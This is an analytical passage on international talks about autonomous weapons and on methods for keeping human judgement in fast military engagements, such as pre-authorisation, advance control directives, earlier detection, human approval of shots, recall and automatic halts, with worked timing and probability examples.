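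The talks ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible instrument by 2028, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The members did not commit to making it binding. The experts will draft it and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement", but the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. The secretary-general had wanted a binding instrument finished by the end of 2026.

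The number of states that support a treaty depends on how support is measured. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call to negotiate an instrument. Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a binding one. By September, 76 states had said they were ready to move to negotiations, and 70 of those were members of the convention.

The last figure matters because Article 8 of the convention provides a second procedure, under which a state can propose a new protocol in writing. If a majority of members agree, which Stop Killer Robots says means at least 65, a negotiating conference follows that any state may attend. In principle, the 70 members are enough. Some former military officials also think governments should prepare for a process outside the convention, according to the Greek site InfoCom.

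Governments have left the convention's talks for such a process before, when they could not reach consensus. They negotiated the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines and the 2008 treaty against cluster munitions this way, and neither the United States nor Russia joined either treaty.

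## Keeping human judgement when seconds are short

While government experts draft rules on autonomous weapons, armed forces already have several ways to keep human judgement in a fast engagement. A commander can make the decision before the attack, or the crew can gain time by detecting the attacker sooner or sheltering from it. Machines can do the tasks that need no judgement, and people can keep a way to stop a weapon after launch.

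### Pre-authorisation and its limits

Pre-authorisation lets a commander decide before an engagement, when there is more time to think. The commander has to foresee what the weapon will encounter, which is easier when the authorisation is narrow. The December 2025 draft from the treaty's expert group, the CCW GGE on LAWS, lists limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. It also says that software should not be able to change a mission's parameters significantly without human involvement, for instance by learning during the mission.

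Limits on time and area reduce the chance of a surprise. Suppose friendly aircraft stray into a gun's zone at random, once every 50 hours on average. The chance of at least one doing so during an authorisation of t hours is

1 − e^(−t/50)

This gives 21 per cent for a 12-hour authorisation and 1 per cent for half an hour. If the gun is allowed to fire in only a quarter of all directions, the 12-hour figure falls to about 6 per cent. But a captain who authorises half an hour at a time has to give the order 24 times in 12 hours. If each airspace check takes five minutes, the checks take two hours in total, and the captain may be tempted to renew the order without checking.

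The type of target matters because some targets can lose their military status between the decision to attack and the strike. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use. This is much less likely with a tank or a warship, which is a military object by nature, and the ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to such objects. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), armed forces already use these weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally away from civilians and often under supervision. It adds that these constraints are loosening.

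The restriction would do little to prevent friendly fire, because a friendly jet is also a military object by nature. Three of the five mistaken shootdowns between 1988 and 2024 were of friendly military aircraft.

The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the intended time and area to end it or get further input from an operator. If the weapon's communications are jammed, it cannot get that input and must end the engagement. Scharre (2023) points out that the earlier version of the directive limited only time. He also notes that the Pentagon now asks for measures that "provide sufficient confidence" in the weapon's behaviour, a weaker requirement than the earlier "ensure".

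Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish direct control, such as an operator's ability to override the machine, from indirect control, which depends on how far people can trust the machine's performance. Pre-authorisation relies mostly on indirect control, and governments disagree about whether that is enough. Türkiye said, according to a United Nations transcript, that the experts' text should not be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

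If the commander is to answer for the conditions, someone has to tell them when the weapon stops working as it did in tests. The faulty identification equipment on USS Gettysburg shows why this monitoring matters. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey in which the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, asked ten officials about ten military AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project once it was in use. The sample was small and included surveillance and planning tools as well as weapons, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

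### Devitt's advance control directives

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes a more thorough form of pre-authorisation. Kate Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, models it on the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide. Her "advance control directive" would work roughly as follows:

1. **Rehearse.** The commander goes through possible situations in a simulator with lawyers, engineers and other experts. They slow fast engagements down so that people can think about each decision. At one-fifteenth of normal speed, a 4-second decision window lasts a minute.
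2. **Write.** The commander signs a document that states what the machine may and may not do.
3. **Operate.** The machine compares its sensor readings with the situations in the directive and acts within the limits set for them.
4. **Review.** The machine records what it did, and the team uses the record to revise the next directive.

Devitt lists nine things the directive would cover. It would describe the machine and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it can operate in, the missions it may carry out, and the legal rules. It would set out the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and divide responsibility between the manufacturer and the people using the machine. It would also cover safety procedures, the recovery of damaged machines, and record-keeping.

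The commander would need many hours in the simulator and training in probability and in how the software reasons. Devitt expects the first directive for a weapon to take a lot of work and later ones to be easier, because the armed forces would build up a library of them. She also argues that a commander who received only selected information could not be morally responsible for the result, so signing a directive, however detailed, is not enough to make the commander responsible.

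The main objection also comes from the medical comparison. Devitt acknowledges extensive evidence that advance care directives do not improve the outcomes that matter, although they have helped some patients. Conditions change quickly near the end of life, and patients struggle to imagine their future situation in enough detail. She replies that a machine can be limited to a few functions that people can plan for, and that it will not change its mind.

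The first part of that reply is persuasive for a gun that shoots at missiles over open sea, but the second seems to weaken her argument. A relative or doctor can notice that the patient never imagined the present situation and set the directive aside, but a machine would keep following it unless someone had programmed it to recognise the difference. An enemy also has good reason to create situations the directive does not cover. Devitt does not report a trial of her proposed method, so nobody yet knows how often commanders would foresee the situations that matter.

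### Detecting the attacker sooner

More time lets a person judge the actual situation instead of an imagined one. The crew on land that detected a 40 m/s drone at 800 metres had 7.5 seconds to decide, after allowing 10 seconds for tracking and aiming. Detecting the drone at 2,000 metres adds 1,200/40 = 30 seconds, which gives the crew 37.5 seconds to decide. A person who needs 15 seconds to review each drone could then review two instead of none, and five people could review ten that arrive together.

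The crew could detect drones farther away without a better sensor by spacing eight sensors, each with a range of 800 metres, evenly around a circle with a radius of 2,000 metres. Together they would cover every direction. But each needs power and a link to the crew, and the enemy can jam the links or destroy the sensors. The circle is also 2.5 times as long as the original one, so roughly 2.5 times as many birds and friendly drones will cross it. The time gained depends on the drone's speed, and at 80 m/s it is only 15 seconds.

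Ukraine has built a much larger network of thousands of microphones that pick up the engine noise of Russian long-range drones. Sound travels slowly and wind can mask it, but microphones are cheap and, unlike radar, give off no signal that reveals their position.

Ships can gain time by raising the radar. If it is moved from 25 to 100 metres above the water, perhaps on a tethered drone, a missile flying at 5 metres comes over the horizon at 50.4 kilometres instead of 29.8. Against the supersonic missile, a crew that wanted time for a second shot would then have 27 seconds to decide instead of 4, enough for an attentive supervisor to use a veto. However, the radar would need about eight times as much power to get an equally strong echo from the greater distance, and a small drone can carry only a small antenna.

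Doubling the number of reviewers can cut the wait for a review by far more than half. If drones arrive at random every 20 seconds on average and each review takes 15 seconds, a drone waits an average of 22.5 seconds for a single reviewer to start on it. With a second reviewer, the average wait falls to between 1 and 2 seconds, because both reviewers are seldom busy at once. The benefit is much smaller when the drones all arrive together. Adding reviewers also doesn't help if they all rely on the same faulty radar picture.

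### Making an early shot less necessary

A crew can wait longer before firing if it will have another chance to stop the attacker. Suppose an outer layer of interceptor drones and an inner gun each stop 60 per cent of attackers, and their failures are independent. Together they stop 84 per cent. If the crew is unsure what an object is and holds back the interceptors, the gun still has a 60 per cent chance of stopping it. With only one layer, holding fire would leave no chance. The second layer requires another weapon and crew, and the outer layer may have to operate where friendly aircraft fly.

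Shelter has a similar effect because it makes mistakenly holding fire less deadly. In the earlier example of troops near civilians, firing saved lives on average if there was at least a 7 per cent chance that the drone was hostile. If trenches and overhead nets mean that a drone that gets through kills a soldier one time in ten instead of one in two, the threshold rises to 33 per cent. If there were also houses behind the drone, firing would on average kill more people than it saved, even if the drone were certainly hostile.

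Both armies in Ukraine have hung nets over roads to catch small drones. The nets work without power or a radio link, and using them carries no risk of mistaking a friendly aircraft for an enemy. But they don't protect a patrol that leaves the road, and a large warhead can destroy them.

Decoys can give a ship's crew more time by drawing a missile away, but only if the missile follows them. They can also confuse the defender's own automatic weapons, as when USS Jarrett's gun fired at another ship's chaff in 1991.

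### Leaving identity and force to a person

Much of an engagement needs no human judgement, so a machine can steer, track and aim while a person decides what the target is and whether to attack it. The YFQ-44A's missile test in July 2026 and the field test of the Ukrainian interceptor LITAVR both divided the work this way. In the drone example, if aiming takes 4 of the 10 seconds and the gun aims while the person is still deciding, the person has 11.5 seconds instead of 7.5. Aiming early is risky, though, because the other side may take a gun or fire-control radar pointed at its aircraft as the start of an attack.

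The machine could save more time by sending only doubtful cases to a person. If the software settled two-thirds of the cases, the reviewer who could check only 20 of the 30 drones that arrived in five minutes would have just ten to check, which would take two and a half minutes.

If software fires whenever its confidence score is high, nobody reviews the mistakes it makes with a high score, and an enemy can try to cause them. Devitt describes a sensor that reports 95 per cent confidence that it has found an enemy truck, when the enemy has set up cardboard wheels to fool it. The figure measures how well the object fits what the software learned in training, so it can be high even when the object is not a truck.

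It would be safer to let the software do no more than dismiss objects, such as birds and drones that identify themselves as friendly, and have a person approve every shot. If the software were confidently wrong, it could let an attacker through, but it could not shoot down an airliner without a person's agreement. This saves the least time in a mass attack, because nearly every object is hostile and the software can dismiss few of them.

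Referring exceptions to a person works best when the machine is slow. Devitt gives the example of the Bluebottle, an uncrewed surveillance vessel that sails by itself until it needs human oversight, for instance to avoid a collision. A remote operator then takes over. Because the vessel moves at only a few knots, the operator usually has minutes to understand the situation.

Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, propose compulsory human approval at set points where a conflict could escalate. In the border drone example, drone B could track A alone, but a person would have to approve the jamming, which would interrupt the exchange before the second drone moved. They also want deeper human involvement when the risk is high and more autonomy when time is short. These aims clash when a decision is both risky and urgent, as when a ship's crew has 19 seconds to tell a missile from a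 jet. Annett and Giordano do not report a trial that shows how to reconcile them.

The experts' text does not seem to settle the question either. According to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, which relays a Washington Post report, the United States and Russia got provisions removed from the text, including one that required a person to check targets identified by AI before a strike.

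### Calling off a weapon or halting it

Some weapons let the operator call off an attack after launch. The American Switchblade, a small drone that crashes into its target, is one example. Its crew can launch early and keep looking at the target while the drone is in flight. But an attentive supervisor needs about 11 seconds to use a veto, and a weapon flying at 100 m/s covers about 1.1 kilometres in that time, so the operator has to start having doubts while the weapon is still at least that far from the target.

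Recalling a weapon also requires a working communications link. Under the expert group's December draft, weapons should be ones that people can deactivate in time "and/or" that destroy or disable themselves. The "or" would allow a weapon that nobody can recall, as long as it eventually switches itself off. Switching off limits how long the weapon stays dangerous, but a person who saw a civilian bus enter the area five minutes before then could not stop the weapon.

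A machine can also stop automatically after a set number of shots. This caps the damage from a repeated error but cannot prevent the first mistake. The two Patriot shootdowns of 2003 came from different batteries ten days apart, so a limit on each battery would not have prevented either. On USS Gettysburg, a mandatory check after the first launch might have stopped the second launch.

An unexpected event can also trigger a halt. If the Gettysburg's equipment had suspended firing whenever aircraft known to be friendly failed to answer its identification signal, the halt could have exposed the fault before anyone fired. But designers have to choose such warning signs beforehand. Devitt notes that software has great difficulty detecting when its own readings are untrustworthy, and that some researchers compare this to the frame problem in cognitive science, the possibly unsolvable problem of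 working out which facts are relevant.

If only one side halts its weapons, it may be left exposed because the enemy's weapons keep coming. A missile flying at 900 m/s travels 9.9 kilometres in the 11 seconds a supervisor takes to check a gun and restart it. If the gun stops after five engagements and ten missiles are approaching, five are still on their way. An enemy who learned the limit could use it up with five cheap drones before sending the missiles. Stock exchanges avoid this problem by stopping all traders at once.

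One compromise is for a ship's defensive gun to stop firing only at objects that could be aircraft, while it continues to shoot at supersonic missiles flying just above the waves. A full halt is much easier to accept for a drone that hunts supply trucks, because its owner would only miss a chance to attack, whereas a ship that stops defending itself could be sunk.

### Limits that both sides accept

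A hotline is too slow to interrupt machines that respond to each other in half a second, but it can help governments prevent a second clash. Limits that both sides agree on beforehand work faster because neither side has to phone the other.

Limits on distance are useful because they give supervisors time to act. Suppose the two states with border drones each agree to keep them 10 kilometres from the border. If both drones then fly straight towards each other at 50 m/s, they take 150 seconds to come within the 5 kilometres at which drone A points its fire-control radar at B. That would be enough time for supervisors on both sides to turn their drones round. The states could also check the agreement by radar, whereas they cannot see from outside whether a person approves a drone's shots. However, each state would lose close surveillance of its own side of the border.

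In 2014, 21 countries with navies in or around the Pacific adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which advises commanders not to aim fire-control radars at ships or aircraft they meet. The code is voluntary and applies only to naval forces. In December 2025, Japan accused Chinese carrier jets of directing their radar at Japanese air force fighters near Okinawa. China rejected the accusation.

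### Which methods survive jamming and mass attack

| Method | Does a person understand the situation? | Can the decision still change the outcome? | Jamming | Mass attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-authorisation | Only as far as the commander foresaw it | Yes, before the weapon is active | Works without a link | Works until a shot limit runs out |
| Earlier detection and more reviewers | Better, if the time brings new evidence | Yes | Fails if sensors lose their links | Helps until reviewers fall behind |
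| Layers and shelter | They allow more time to find out | Yes, because a later shot remains possible | Nets and trenches still work | Enough attackers can overwhelm them |
| Person decides, machine aims | Depends on the display and other evidence | Yes, if approval comes in time | Fails for remote weapons | Approvals form a queue |
| Recall | Often better near the target | Until the last few seconds | Fails without a link | Each operator can watch only a few weapons |
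| Automatic halt | A person can look again | Only for later shots | Works on board | May leave the defender exposed |
| Agreed limits | Both sides know the rule beforehand | Yes, before the machines meet | Can fail if drones lose their position | Little use once war has begun |

When jamming and a mass attack happen at the same time, pre-authorisation and physical shelter remain the most effective methods. But pre-authorisation also gives a person the least knowledge of the particular target. A base commander could limit this problem by normally requiring human approval and allowing automatic fire only when more drones arrive than the reviewers can check. The authorisation might last ten minutes and cover a sector with no houses behind it.

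The enemy could trigger the change by sending enough cheap drones, perhaps while a friendly aircraft was returning. The commander would therefore have to choose a sector that friendly aircraft never use, and accept that some drones may get through elsewhere.
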